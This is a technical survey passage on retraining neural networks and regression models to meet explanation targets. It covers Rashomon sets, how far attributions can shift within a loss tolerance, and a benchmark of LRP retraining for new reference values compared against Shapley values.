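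Every model of the form f = ax₁ + (1 − a)x₂ fits just as well. At the input (3, 3), with a baseline of zero, its attributions are 3a and 3(1 − a). They are equal if a = ½, and they are 300 and −297 if a = 100. Conservation holds in every case because the two attributions add up to the output, 3. Any of these pairs could be the target, and a model could match it without increasing the prediction loss.

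Each explanation is also faithful to its own model. For example, f = x₁ ignores the second thermometer. The models' outputs differ only when the two features differ, which never happens in the data. If the second thermometer breaks and reads 0 while the first reads 3, f = x₁ outputs 3, f = x₂ outputs 0, and the model with a = 100 outputs 300. Choosing between the explanations therefore means choosing how the model behaves on inputs that are not in the training data.

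### Why a gradient at one point may reveal little

Models with nearly identical outputs can have different explanations even without redundant features. The functions x and x + 0.001 · sin(10,000x) never differ by more than 0.001, but the first has a gradient of 1 everywhere, while the second's gradient ranges from −9 to 11. Averaging gradients along a line doesn't prevent such differences. Adding 0.001 · sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) to a model of two features changes no output on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), yet at (1, 1) it raises the integrated gradients of the first feature by 10 and lowers those of the second by 10.

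Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, prove a general result of this kind. They measure the flexibility of a class of functions by its Rademacher complexity, which is how well the best-fitting function in the class matches random labels of +1 or −1 on n data points, averaged over many random labellings. A class that can fit any labels scores high, and a class with a single function scores zero. They call an explanation informative if knowing both it and the prediction leaves a less complex class of candidate functions than knowing the prediction alone.

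For linear functions, one output and one gradient determine the whole function, so a gradient is as informative as possible. For functions that only have to be within a small distance of a linear one, knowing the gradient at a point x₀ does not reduce the complexity. The proof takes the function that best fits the random labels and bends it in a tiny neighbourhood of x₀ that contains none of the n points, until its gradient at x₀ has the required value. The function doesn't change anywhere else, so it fits the labels as well as before. The same result holds for the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1.

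This construction suggests that a flexible enough model could be retrained to meet a gradient target at every annotated example by changing only in tiny neighbourhoods of those examples, and still use the forbidden feature everywhere else. Günther and colleagues show that gradients become informative again if the functions have limited gradients and curvature, or if the explanation holds throughout a region around the point. Their theorems are about which functions exist, but ordinary training may never find such jagged ones. Still, the theorems are a reason to measure explanation fit on slightly altered copies of the annotated examples as well as on new examples.

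### The price of a target in linear regression

In linear regression, the cost of a target has an exact formula. Let the features have mean zero, let ŵ be the weights with the lowest mean squared error, and let H be the second-moment matrix, whose entry Hᵢⱼ is the average of xᵢxⱼ over the data. The loss is quadratic and has zero slope at ŵ, so for any other weights w

L(w) = L(ŵ) + (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)

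With a baseline of zero, the attribution of feature i is wᵢxᵢ. If its target for one example is t, the weight has to become t/xᵢ, a change of Δ = t/xᵢ − ŵᵢ. The other weights can adjust to limit the damage. Minimising the quadratic term with wᵢ fixed gives

w − ŵ = Δ · (column i of H⁻¹) / (H⁻¹)ᵢᵢ

Putting this back into the loss shows that the target raises the mean squared error by at least

(t − ŵᵢxᵢ)² / (xᵢ² (H⁻¹)ᵢᵢ)

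A loss tolerance of ε therefore lets the attribution move away from its original value by at most

|xᵢ| √(ε (H⁻¹)ᵢᵢ)

The term (H⁻¹)ᵢᵢ measures how redundant feature i is. Its reciprocal is the mean squared error of predicting feature i from the other features by linear regression. For two features with variance 1 and correlation ρ, (H⁻¹)ᵢᵢ is 1/(1 − ρ²). The table gives the largest shift at xᵢ = 1 for ε = 0.01, and the smallest ε that allows a weight to change from 1 to 0.

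| Correlation | (H⁻¹)ᵢᵢ | Largest shift | Cost of removing the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.12 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 500 | 2.24 | 0.002 |

Moderate correlation barely increases the shift, but the shift grows quickly as the correlation approaches 1. At exactly 1, H has no inverse and the shift can be arbitrarily large, as with the two thermometers. In the earlier trade-off example, x₁ + 2x₂, removing feature 2 completely raises the loss by 4 if the features are independent, but by only 0.08 if their correlation is 0.99.

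The shift barely changes the average loss because the change in the second weight offsets the change in the first. At a correlation of 0.99, raising the first weight by 0.71 lowers the second by 0.70, so the output at (1, 1) changes by less than 0.01. The output at (1, −1) changes by 1.41, but such an input is about 14 standard deviations from typical data, so it hardly affects the average.

Meeting targets for several features at once can change a model's output far more than meeting any one of them alone. At the same correlation, raising either weight by 0.71 produces a mean squared output change of 0.01 if the other weight is free to adjust. Raising both by 0.71 produces a change of 2.00, 200 times as large. Attribution can therefore move between correlated features with little effect on the output, but their total attribution is almost fixed if the output must stay nearly the same.

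The permitted shift also depends on the size of xᵢ. At xᵢ = 0.1 it is a tenth of the value in the table, because a given change in the weight has less effect on the attribution. A linear model has only one weight per feature, so a target for one example determines that feature's attribution in all the others. A neural network doesn't have this restriction, which is one reason its attributions can follow a detailed map.

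### Attributions across the Rashomon set

The permitted shift is half the width of an interval that contains the attributions of every linear model in the Rashomon set. Coker, Rudin and King (2018), in *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, studied intervals of this kind to find out how far a researcher could push a published result by adjusting the data or the settings of an analysis. Their interval runs from the smallest to the largest value of a statistic, such as a regression coefficient, over all models whose loss stays under a chosen limit.

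One example uses 40 winged aphids with 19 measurements each. The task is to pick the four measurements that best preserve the structure of the full dataset, with loss measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Allowing a loss 0.59 above the minimum admits a set of four that shares no measurement with the best set. With an allowance of 1.66, each of the 19 measurements appears in at least one acceptable set.

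Coker and colleagues also show that if the loss corresponds to a statistical likelihood, the interval is an ordinary confidence interval for a suitable loss limit. This helps in judging whether ε is large. In linear regression with normally distributed noise of variance σ², a 95 per cent confidence interval corresponds to ε ≈ 3.84σ²/n, where n is the number of examples. For σ² = 1 and n = 1,000, that is about 0.004. A tolerance of 0.01 then lets a weight move 3.2 standard errors from its best estimate, or 32 with 100,000 examples. A small loss tolerance can thus admit models whose weights are clearly wrong as estimates of how the data arose. This is a problem for anyone using the attributions to learn about the world, but less so for someone who only wants acceptable predictions.

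Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, extend the calculation from single coefficients to any quantity that is a linear function of the weights, including an attribution, the difference between two attributions, or a prediction. For squared loss, the Rashomon set of a linear model is an ellipsoid centred on ŵ. If the quantity is aᵀw, its smallest and largest values are

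aᵀŵ ± √(ε · aᵀH⁻¹a)

Choosing a vector a with xᵢ in position i and zeros elsewhere gives the formula for a single attribution. (Laberge and colleagues use ε for the total permitted loss, whereas here it is the excess over the minimum.)

They applied the method to the prices of 1,446 houses. They first dropped one feature from every strongly correlated pair because they expected correlation to widen the intervals, which is consistent with the table above. They then allowed an extra error of 200 dollars, which is small for houses that cost between 50,000 and 500,000 dollars. For the cheapest house, the missing garage had a negative attribution in the best model, but the sign varied across the models in the set. In all of them, the house's low quality and very small first floor reduced the predicted price more than most other features did.

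The models in the set gave predictions for this house ranging from 40,000 to 83,000 dollars. By conservation, their attributions add up to different totals, so some of the variation in an attribution may come from different predictions rather than different explanations of the same prediction.

The ellipsoid also appears in kernel ridge regression, which can fit curved functions although its outputs are linear in its coefficients. Laberge and colleagues used kernel ridge regression to imitate COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They compared a 22-year-old Black man who had no prior offences and scored 6 with a 54-year-old white man who had three and scored 3. For the best model, integrated gradients attributed part of the gap to race. Some models with a loss at most 2 per cent higher gave race a negative attribution, but in every model within that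 limit, age had a positive attribution and was the most important feature. These results do not establish how COMPAS itself behaves, because the imitation used 7 features and COMPAS uses 137.

Retraining cannot produce every target explanation, even when many good models exist, because some attributions barely change from one model to another. Laberge and colleagues trained 1,000 decision trees on census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, and considered every forest containing at least 798 of them. The predictions for one woman ranged from 0.04 to 0.20, but the attribution to her gender was close to zero in all of the forests. None of them could match a target that gave gender a large share of her prediction.

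### What carries over to deep networks

Laberge and colleagues suggest that the Rashomon set of a neural network may be too large to estimate realistically. Near the original weights, however, a version of the regression formula still applies. Suppose the original network is at a minimum of the loss. Let G be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and let J be the vector of derivatives of one attribution with respect to the weights. A small change δ in the weights raises the loss by about ½δᵀGδ and moves the attribution by about Jᵀδ. If G has an inverse, the largest shift within a loss tolerance of ε is approximately

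√(2ε · JᵀG⁻¹J)

In linear regression, G = 2H and J contains only xᵢ, so the approximation reduces to the exact formula. Redundancy still matters, because changing an attribution raises the loss only slightly if the weights that control it have little effect on the loss. But the approximation is reliable only for small changes, and in a large network G usually has no inverse.

To see why, suppose that the loss is the squared difference from the original network's outputs. Each training example contributes one term to G, so with N examples and one output, G constrains at most N independent directions in weight space. A network with a million weights and 10,000 training examples therefore has at least 990,000 independent directions that leave every output on the training data unchanged, to a first approximation. An output band requires outputs to match on fewer examples, so it leaves at least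 as many of these directions. If an attribution changes along any of them, the approximation sets no limit on how far it can move. The actual limit depends on curvature that the approximation ignores, so the figure of 0.71 for correlated features has no direct counterpart in a deep network.

These directions preserve the outputs only on the training examples. The outputs can change on other inputs, as they did with the broken thermometer, so ε needs to be measured on separate data.

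Experiments confirm that networks with similar outputs can have different explanations. Laberge and colleagues trained five small networks on the same 1,000 examples of a known function with four features. The networks' typical errors on new data were between 0.47 and 0.62, for a target with a standard deviation of 4.91. At one test input, the true function treated the first two features identically, but the features' Shapley values averaged 3.90 and 4.65 across the networks. Four networks ranked the second feature above the first. The fifth did not, and it had the second-lowest error. All five ranked both features above the third.

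*Rashomon in the Streets* (Spieker, Betten and colleagues, 2025) found significant disagreement in a more realistic task, explaining a car's actions from descriptions of traffic scenes. It compared 100 tree-based models, whose performance differed by at most 2 per cent, and 32 neural networks within 5 per cent of the best. It also describes a 2023 experiment that is closer to retraining. Müller and colleagues trained models from different starting weights to give exactly the same outputs on a dataset, and the models' explanations still disagreed significantly.

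More data can reduce the disagreement. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) trained several kinds of model on increasingly large samples from five public datasets and compared their Shapley values. The explanations varied widely below 128 examples and gradually converged as the samples grew. None of the models was a neural network. Larger samples also help only with disagreement that comes from chance patterns in the data. If two inputs always match, such as readings from two thermometers, more data will not show which one a model should use.

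In *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets*, Li, Barnard and Deng (2024) show how to explore the models around an existing network. Listing every candidate is infeasible even for small decision trees, since there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees of depth 4 on ten yes-or-no features. Li and colleagues instead keep the reference network fixed and add a layer in front of it that transforms the inputs. Each transformation gives a new model, which they accept if its loss is within the tolerance of the reference network's loss. The reference need not be the best possible network, so the original model can serve as the reference in retraining.

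If the extra layer multiplies each feature by a constant, the search can only rescale features that the reference model already uses. For example, if a linear model has weights (1, 1) and its two features have a correlation of 0.99, multiplying the inputs by 1.7 and 0.3 changes the weights to 1.7 and 0.3, with a mean squared change in output of only about 0.01. This is close to the largest shift that the formula permits. But if the reference model ignores a feature, no multiplier can make that feature matter. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that a target is unattainable, although sampling a model with the desired attributions proves that it is attainable.

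Li and colleagues point out that the choice of metric also changes which models count as equally good. Class probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 have nearly the same loss as 0.49 and 0.51, but they lead to opposite decisions. Conversely, doubling a classifier's score for every input leaves each decision, and therefore the accuracy, unchanged, but it doubles all the attributions. A tolerance on accuracy alone can thus let explanations change much more than a tolerance on the loss. Studies cited by Günther and colleagues have found that people can exploit this kind of freedom to train networks that show misleading explanations while losing little accuracy.

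### When a required explanation helps learning

An explanation target can also improve predictions, if it contains knowledge that the labels do not supply. Pukdee and colleagues analyse when this happens. Their theory concerns models that satisfy the constraint in expectation, meaning that the average explanation loss over all the data the model might meet, and not just over the annotated examples, is at most c. Call the original class of models F and the smaller class that meets this condition F_c. For a model chosen to make the fewest mistakes on n labelled examples, the error rate on new data is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most

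(lowest error rate in F_c) + 2Rₙ(F_c) + 2√(ln(4/δ) / 2n)

where Rₙ is the Rademacher complexity for n points. The exact theorem uses a slightly tighter cap in the first term and a slightly looser one in the second, because a finite number of annotated examples gives only an estimate of the average explanation loss.

Without a target, nearly the same bound holds with F in place of F_c. The target lowers the second term (complexity) but may raise the first (error), so it helps if complexity falls by more than error rises. The complexity term shrinks as n grows, so the target helps most when labels are scarce.

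For linear models, Pukdee and colleagues calculate how much complexity a target removes. The inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, the weights have length at most B, and the target requires the gradient to point within an angle τ of a given direction. The usual bound on the complexity, B/√n, is then multiplied by

p · sin τ + (1 − p)/2, where p = erf(√d · sin τ / √2)

and erf is the error function from statistics. With 1,000 features and an angle of 0.1 radians, or about 6 degrees, this factor is 0.10. Because the bound falls with the square root of n, the same value would otherwise take 100 times as many labels. With 10 features the factor is only 0.40.

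The bound is not tight, though, so the actual benefit may be larger than the formula guarantees. With 1,000 features and a stricter angle of 0.01 radians, the factor rises to 0.38. But every model within 0.01 radians is also within 0.1, so the stricter class cannot be more flexible, and the factor of 0.10 still applies.

The second result covers networks with one hidden layer of m ReLU units. The target requires the network's input gradient to stay within τ of a reference network's gradient almost everywhere. If the output weights have a total size of at most B and the inputs have a typical length of C, the complexity is at most 3τmC/√n with the target and 2BC/√n without it. The bound with the target is smaller when τ is below 2B/(3m). For 100 units and B = 10, this threshold is about 0.067, and at τ = 0.01 the bound with the target is 15 per cent of the bound without it.

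The proof uses the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient at the boundaries where hidden units switch on. The size of each jump depends on the unit's weights, so two networks can have similar gradients on both sides of every boundary only if their boundaries coincide and the corresponding weights are close, or if any unmatched units have very small weights. The gradients therefore almost determine the network.

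This result is compatible with Günther and colleagues' finding that gradients give no information about complex functions, because the two rest on different assumptions. Günther and colleagues consider a gradient at a single point and functions that can bend anywhere, whereas Pukdee and colleagues consider gradients across the whole input space and a network with a fixed number of units, which can bend only along m boundaries. Most practical targets fall between these cases, with a few hundred annotated examples and a large network, and neither theorem establishes how much such targets help.

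### Training towards the constrained class

Pukdee and colleagues also provide a training method that follows from the theory. Because an explanation loss is slower to differentiate than the prediction loss, their method separates the two, so training can spend different numbers of steps on each. It alternates between two networks, a student and a teacher:

1. The teacher learns to reproduce the student's outputs on unlabelled examples, with a penalty if its average explanation loss on the annotated examples exceeds the cap.
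2. The student learns from the labelled examples and, on the unlabelled ones, from the teacher's outputs.

The first step is similar to retraining an original model for a new explanation, because it changes the attributions while changing the outputs as little as possible. The teacher can be a simpler network than the student, so that this step takes less computation.

In one test, Pukdee and colleagues generated data from a known function and supplied its exact gradient at 20 points, along with 1,000 unlabelled examples. When the function was linear, both methods that used explanations did much better than those that did not, because the gradient gave them the slope and they had only the constant left to learn. When the function was a small neural network, the alternating method had the lowest error if labels were scarce. With enough labels, ordinary self-training, which uses the same unlabelled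 data but no explanations, did equally well. Nothing in self-training pushes the model's gradients towards the target, so its low prediction error was not evidence that its explanations matched.

Two further tests, on YouTube comments and Yelp reviews, used imperfect explanations. These came from a simple hand-written rule, such as checking whether a review contains the word "delicious". The alternating method was the most accurate for most of the label counts tested. Some of its advantage over a plain penalty may come from the unlabelled data, which the penalty method does not use, so the comparison with self-training is the fairer test of the explanations.

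Other work also finds the largest gains when labels are scarce. *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) reports better generalisation and faster training on small image datasets. In one setting with 50 training images, five of them from the rarer class, explanations for those five alone improved results significantly. *PAC Learnability under Explanation-Preserving Graph Perturbations* (2024) constructs a case in which learning with explanations needs arbitrarily fewer labelled examples than learning without them, though such a gain may not be typical.

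### If the target is wrong

The benefits depend on the target being at least approximately true. The bound of Pukdee and colleagues still holds for a false target, but it then compares the trained model with the best model that satisfies that target. More labels reduce the bound's complexity term but do not recover the accuracy lost by satisfying a false target.

The theory also assumes that annotations on some examples carry information about the others. If a person marks the background in 100 photographs, the marks are useful for new photographs only if some learnable rule connects an image to its background. Pukdee and colleagues note that without such a connection, it is unclear what it would mean to satisfy the constraint on a new example. Simpler rules need fewer annotations. For example, a linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so one correct annotation of it is enough.

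Linear regression makes it possible to calculate how wrong a target can be and still help. Suppose the target fixes one weight at a value that differs from the true weight by Δ. The mistake raises the expected squared error by Δ²/(H⁻¹)ᵢᵢ, by the same formula as before. Having one weight fewer to estimate from noisy labels lowers it by σ²/n, if the error is averaged over the inputs in the training data. The target helps if

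|Δ| < σ √((H⁻¹)ᵢᵢ / n)

The right-hand side is the standard error of the weight, so a target improves predictions only if it is closer to the truth than a typical estimate from the labels. With two independent features, noise of variance 1 and a target that is off by 0.71, fixing the weight at the target makes predictions worse from the second labelled example onwards. If the features have a correlation of 0.99, the break-even point is about 100 examples. At that correlation, using the wrong target still lowers the expected error by 0.01 with 50 examples, but raises the error by 0.009 with 1,000.

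## Tests against Shapley values: retraining a regression network for a new reference value

Retraining can change a network's attributions while preserving its outputs, but the new attributions are not necessarily better than the old ones. To judge them, researchers need a correct explanation for comparison, which they rarely have. Letzgus and colleagues could compute one for small regression networks, because Shapley values are practical to compute for a dozen or so inputs. They retrained the networks so that layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) would explain the difference between the output and a reference value ỹ. They then measured how close the LRP scores came to Shapley values for the same difference.

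### Why LRP needs a different network

Shapley values and integrated gradients can adopt a new reference value without retraining. Both apply to any function, so we only need to subtract ỹ from the output and clip the result at zero, as in the auction example. In *XpertAI*, Letzgus and colleagues confirm that this is enough for methods that remove features or integrate gradients. LRP has no baseline input to adjust, and subtracting ỹ changes only the bias of the output neuron.

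In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) regard LRP's dependence on the weights as a defect. They propose implementation invariance, the requirement that networks with the same outputs have the same attributions, even if their weights differ. LRP does not meet this requirement because it replaces derivatives with ratios of finite differences, which do not obey the chain rule in general.

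*Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) adds neurons to an image classifier so that their contributions cancel in the next layer and the outputs stay the same. Under an LRP rule that follows only positive contributions, nearly all the attribution moves to parts of the image that have no influence on the explained output.

Letzgus and colleagues use this dependence by looking for a network with nearly the same outputs whose internal structure leads LRP to explain f(x) − ỹ properly. Some networks with the right outputs have very misleading LRP scores, so the result has to be checked against a standard that does not depend on the weights. Shapley values meet this requirement because, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes, they satisfy implementation invariance.

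### The retraining objective

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose ỹ and use the original network f to compute g(x) = f(x) − ỹ for every training example.
2. Make a copy of the network, ĝ, that starts from the original weights θ.
3. Keep only the examples for which g(x) lies in the output band, from τ− to τ+.
4. Train the copy to output g(x) on those examples, while preventing it from simply shifting its last bias.
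5. Apply LRP to the copy.

The objective for the fourth step is an ordinary squared error:

E(θ) = Σₙ (ĝ(xₙ; θ) − g(xₙ))² · 1[τ− ≤ g(xₙ) ≤ τ+]

The last factor is 1 for examples inside the band and 0 for all others. In the auction with ỹ = 1000, an item has a target of 150 if the original network's predicted price for it is 1150.

This objective has no explanation loss, so a training step takes no longer than usual. The attributions change only if training alters the activations and weights that LRP uses, and the objective does not reward better attributions.

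The targets come from the original network, not from labels, so the copy has to learn the original's mistakes too. This suits the purpose of explaining the original network's predictions. The copy also keeps the original unit of measurement, which a classifier that sorts examples into output ranges would lose.

### The solution that changes only a bias

Training can meet this objective perfectly without changing the explanation in any useful way. At the start, the copy outputs f(xₙ) and the target is f(xₙ) − ỹ, so the error on every example is

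f(xₙ) − (f(xₙ) − ỹ) = ỹ

For ỹ = 0.5, the mean squared error is 0.25. Because the error is the same for all examples, lowering the output neuron's bias b by ỹ removes it without changing any other weight.

Gradient descent may not end at exactly this point, because it also changes the weights from active hidden units. The derivative of the squared error is 2ỹ for the bias and 2ỹaⱼ for the weight wⱼ from hidden unit j, where aⱼ is the unit's activation. But the bias-only solution is exact and close to the starting point, so training can easily finish at or near it.

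The effect on the attributions depends on how LRP treats biases. If the bias takes its own share of the output, hidden unit j receives

Rⱼ = aⱼwⱼ / (Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ + b) · (Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ + b) = aⱼwⱼ

The bias cancels, so the attributions of all the inputs stay the same, and the change of −ỹ is left over as an unexplained amount. If the bias takes no share, the unit receives

Rⱼ = aⱼwⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼwⱼ · (f(x) − ỹ)

Each attribution is then its old value multiplied by (f(x) − ỹ)/f(x). The scores add up to the right total but keep their old proportions. The same kind of rescaling gave 41 to a bidder who had no part in the seller's gain.

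Letzgus and colleagues recommend checking that the attributions sum to f(x) − ỹ. This check detects the bias-only solution in the first case but not in the second.

### Four networks for one auction

The auction shows how much depends on where in the network the shift takes place. For bids of zero or more, Letzgus and colleagues write the price as a network with three hidden units:

max(x₁, x₂) = ½ max(0, x₁ + x₂) + ½ max(0, x₁ − x₂) + ½ max(0, x₂ − x₁)

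For bids of 1100 and 900, the units contribute 1000, 100 and 0 to the price. In their benchmark, Letzgus and colleagues use LRP-γ with γ = 2.5 in the first layer, which multiplies positive weights by 3.5, and γ = 0 in the second. This splits the first unit's 1000 into 550 and 450. The second unit's inputs count as 3.5 × 1100 = 3850 and −900, so its 100 splits into 131 and −31. The totals are 681 and 419, fairly close to the Shapley values of 650 and 450.

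The table compares this network with three others that output the price minus 1000 for these bids. Biases receive no attribution. The Shapley values of the clipped function are 100 and 0.

| Network | Output | Bidder 1 | Bidder 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1100 | 681 | 419 |
| Output bias lowered by 1000 | 100 | 62 | 38 |
| Bias of the first hidden unit lowered by 2000 | 100 | 131 | −31 |
| max(0, x₁ − 1000) + max(0, x₂ − 1000) | 100 | 100 | 0 |

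The second network is the bias-only solution. The third makes the shift inside the network. Its first hidden unit, which represents the sum of the bids, no longer contributes, so only the difference between the bids remains. The third network's squared error against the Shapley values is 36 per cent lower than that of the bias-only solution. The fourth network has one unit per bidder and matches the Shapley values exactly.

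In this example, the networks with better explanations are correct for fewer auctions. The bias-only network always outputs the price minus 1000. The third network is correct only if the bids average at least 1000. For bids of 300 and 200, it outputs 50 instead of −700. The fourth is correct only if exactly one bid is above 1000. For bids of 1100 and 1050, it outputs 150 instead of 100. If the training data contained no auction with two high bids, that mistake would not increase the loss.

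### Forcing the change into the network

Letzgus and colleagues suggest avoiding the bias-only solution by either freezing the top layer's biases at their original values or adding penalties to the objective. In *XpertAI*, they again found it important to freeze the output bias, but they do not report how results differ without it.

Letzgus and colleagues also discuss freezing other parts of the network. Retraining may change the original solution substantially, so it can help to freeze the lower layers, which extract generic features, and train only the top ones. One can also freeze all the weights and adjust only the biases of the hidden units, which keeps the existing features. The third network in the auction table was retrained this way. Each restriction makes the target harder to reach, so they advise monitoring whether the copy can still learn it.

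Freezing the output bias forces the shift to happen elsewhere in the network, but that place may not be sensible. Suppose one hidden unit is active for every training example. Lowering that unit's bias can shift all outputs by the same amount, as long as the unit stays active. The whole reduction of ỹ is then attributed to the features that feed this unit, even if they are unrelated to the difference from the reference value.

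### Choosing the output band

In the benchmark, targets are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and the band runs from −0.3 to infinity, so an example counts if f(x) − ỹ ≥ −0.3. The output must be at least 0.2 when ỹ = 0.5, and at least 0.5 when ỹ = 0.8. When ỹ is 0.3 or less, the band excludes almost no examples. The band has no upper limit, which makes sense because the benchmark only explains predictions above ỹ.

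With a narrower band, the copy has less to represent. If a seller wants to know why some items sell for a little over 1000, the copy does not have to learn what separates items worth 100 from items worth 900. It can use its hidden units for the finer differences, so LRP is more likely to show them. Each pass through the data is also quicker because there are fewer examples.

The disadvantage is that the data determine the copy less firmly, because selecting examples by their output leaves fewer of them and creates correlations between features. For example, let f = x₁ + x₂, where the features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. With ỹ = 0 and a band from −0.3 to 0.3, the sum of the features hardly varies among the selected examples, so a high x₁ nearly always comes with a low x₂, and their correlation is about −0.97.

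A copy that halves both weights has a mean squared error of only 0.0075 inside the band, compared with 0.5 over all the data. At the input (1, −1), the correct attributions with a baseline of zero are 1 and −1, while the copy's are 0.5 and −0.5. Both pairs sum to zero, so neither the output nor the conservation check reveals the error. The benchmark's one-sided band is much less restrictive than the band in this example.

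Letzgus and colleagues recommend excluding examples far from ỹ, but only as long as the copy still generalises well. *XpertAI* replaces the band with a loss that keeps every example. Letzgus (2024), in *XAI for understanding deep neural networks in regression*, a thesis, presents it as an extension of the retraining approach. The network gets several outputs, each responsible for one range of the original prediction. With s for such an output, z for the original prediction counted from the bottom of the range, and τ for the width of the range, the loss is

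- max(0, s) if the original prediction is below the range,
- |s − z| if it is inside the range,
- max(0, τ − s) if it is above the range.

For a range from 1000 to 1200 and an auction priced at 300, any output of zero or less adds nothing to the loss, but an output of 150 adds 150. Under the band, the same mistake would add nothing. A final clipping step limits each output to its range.

### Training data and when to stop

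The copy needs training data with the same distribution as the original data, or one close to it. Privacy rules, closed sources or the size of a dataset can make this impossible. Retraining also takes a lot of compute for large models, because each new reference value requires another run.

With unsuitable data, the copy can reproduce the original network's outputs for different reasons, like the two models that each use a different thermometer. Letzgus and colleagues describe two ways this can mislead. The copy may learn a shortcut that the original never used, so the explanation shows a fault the original lacks. Or the copy may drop a shortcut that the original used, which hides a weakness from anyone using the explanation to check the model.

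*XpertAI* addresses this problem by randomly switching off hidden activations during training. The copied part of the network must match the original even when some activations are off, so it cannot freely replace one source of information with another. Letzgus and colleagues say this step is crucial and makes the Shapley values of the two networks similar. Their 2021 procedure has no equivalent step.

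They recommend training until the error is about as low as the original network's, instead of for a fixed number of epochs. This can be a loose standard. Suppose the labels have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the original network explains 90 per cent of their variance. Its typical error is then about 0.06. If a copy stops at that error and a prediction lies 0.1 above ỹ, the copy's typical error is more than half of the 0.1 that the attributions are meant to divide. The copy should be able to reach a lower error, because it learns from the original network's outputs, which contain no noise.

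Even a very low output error is weak evidence that the attributions are right. Higgs and colleagues compared the attributions of their Lorenz-63 forecasting network with explanations derived from the system's equations. The two could differ most where the forecasts were best. In the stable parts of the system, small errors do not grow quickly, so a network can forecast well there even if its sensitivities are wrong.

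### The benchmark

Letzgus and colleagues used five datasets, three of them synthetic:

| Dataset | Inputs | Predicted quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 8 | The largest of the inputs |
| Linear | 8 | A linear function of four of the inputs |
| Friedman | 4 | A nonlinear function of independent inputs |
| Diabetes | 10 | Disease progression in 442 patients |
| Boston | 13 | 506 housing values |

Each network had one hidden layer of 256 ReLU units and a single linear output, and explained more than 90 per cent of the variance.

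They chose three reference values for each network with the formula

ỹ_q = q · f_max + (1 − q) · f(0), for q = 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75

where f_max is the network's highest output and f(0) is its output when all inputs are zero. Because they had standardised the features, an input of zeros is the average input. The subscript is therefore a position between f(0) and the maximum, not an output level. If f(0) is 0.4 and the maximum is 1, the three reference values are 0.55, 0.70 and 0.85.

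This choice of ỹ suits the clipped function g⁺ from the auction example, from which the Shapley values are computed. Every ỹ is above f(0), so g⁺ is zero at the average input. With that input as the baseline, the Shapley values therefore sum to f(x) − ỹ for any prediction above ỹ. The evaluation leaves out predictions below ỹ, where clipping does not work. In the auction example, the band for the highest reference value starts at 0.55, so even the average input, whose output is 0.4, falls outside it.

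They compared retraining with two simple adjustments of the original LRP scores, neither of which requires any training. Shifting subtracts the same amount from each of the d features:

Rᵢ′ = Rᵢ − ỹ/d

Scaling multiplies all the scores by one factor:

Rᵢ′ = Rᵢ · (f(x) − ỹ)/f(x)

When biases receive no share, scaling gives exactly the same scores as the bias-only solution. Comparing retraining with scaling therefore measures what the copy gains by changing parameters other than its output bias.

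The error is the mean squared difference between the scores and the Shapley values, divided by the same quantity for random attributions that add up to f(x) − ỹ. An error of 0 is a perfect match, and an error of 1 is no better than random. This measure also depends on the size of each attribution, unlike tests that use only the ranking of the features. The error bars come from ten repetitions of every experiment.

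### The results

Retraining had a lower average error than scaling in all 15 combinations of dataset and reference value. The table shows nine of them, with the percentage reduction calculated from the unrounded figures.

| Dataset | q | Scaling | Retraining | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 0.25 | 0.332 ± 0.015 | 0.276 ± 0.014 | 17% |
| Max | 0.5 | 0.260 ± 0.017 | 0.204 ± 0.015 | 22% |
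| Max | 0.75 | 0.238 ± 0.022 | 0.202 ± 0.016 | 15% |
| Friedman | 0.25 | 0.207 ± 0.037 | 0.184 ± 0.038 | 11% |
| Friedman | 0.5 | 0.219 ± 0.044 | 0.153 ± 0.042 | 30% |
| Friedman | 0.75 | 0.271 ± 0.121 | 0.172 ± 0.105 | 37% |
| Boston | 0.25 | 0.359 ± 0.029 | 0.355 ± 0.043 | 1% |
| Boston | 0.5 | 0.382 ± 0.041 | 0.332 ± 0.044 | 13% |
| Boston | 0.75 | 0.829 ± 0.098 | 0.824 ± 0.123 | 1% |

Letzgus and colleagues report an overall reduction in error of 17 per cent, with reductions ranging from 3 per cent on Boston to more than 27 per cent on Friedman. The average of the 15 separate reductions is also 17 per cent. Averaging the errors first gives a smaller reduction of 15 per cent, from 0.35 to 0.30, because the large Boston errors then count for more. Restructuring, which rewrites the last layers by calculation instead of training them, had a slightly lower overall error than retraining.

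These are squared errors, so a 17 per cent reduction lowers the typical error of an attribution by only about 9 per cent. Retraining improves on an adjustment that takes very little computation, but most of the distance from the Shapley values remains. For the highest reference value on Boston, both sets of attributions are little better than random.

The error bars also limit how much can be concluded from individual rows. The ranges for scaling and retraining do not overlap in only 4 of the 15 combinations, two on the max dataset and two on the linear one. On Friedman, where the average gain is largest, they overlap at all three reference values. Letzgus and colleagues do not say whether the bars are standard deviations or standard errors. If they are standard deviations, the uncertainty in each ten-run average is about a third of what the bars show. Retraining does better in all 15 combinations,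 which is stronger evidence than any single row, but the results are not independent because the three reference values for each dataset share the same data.

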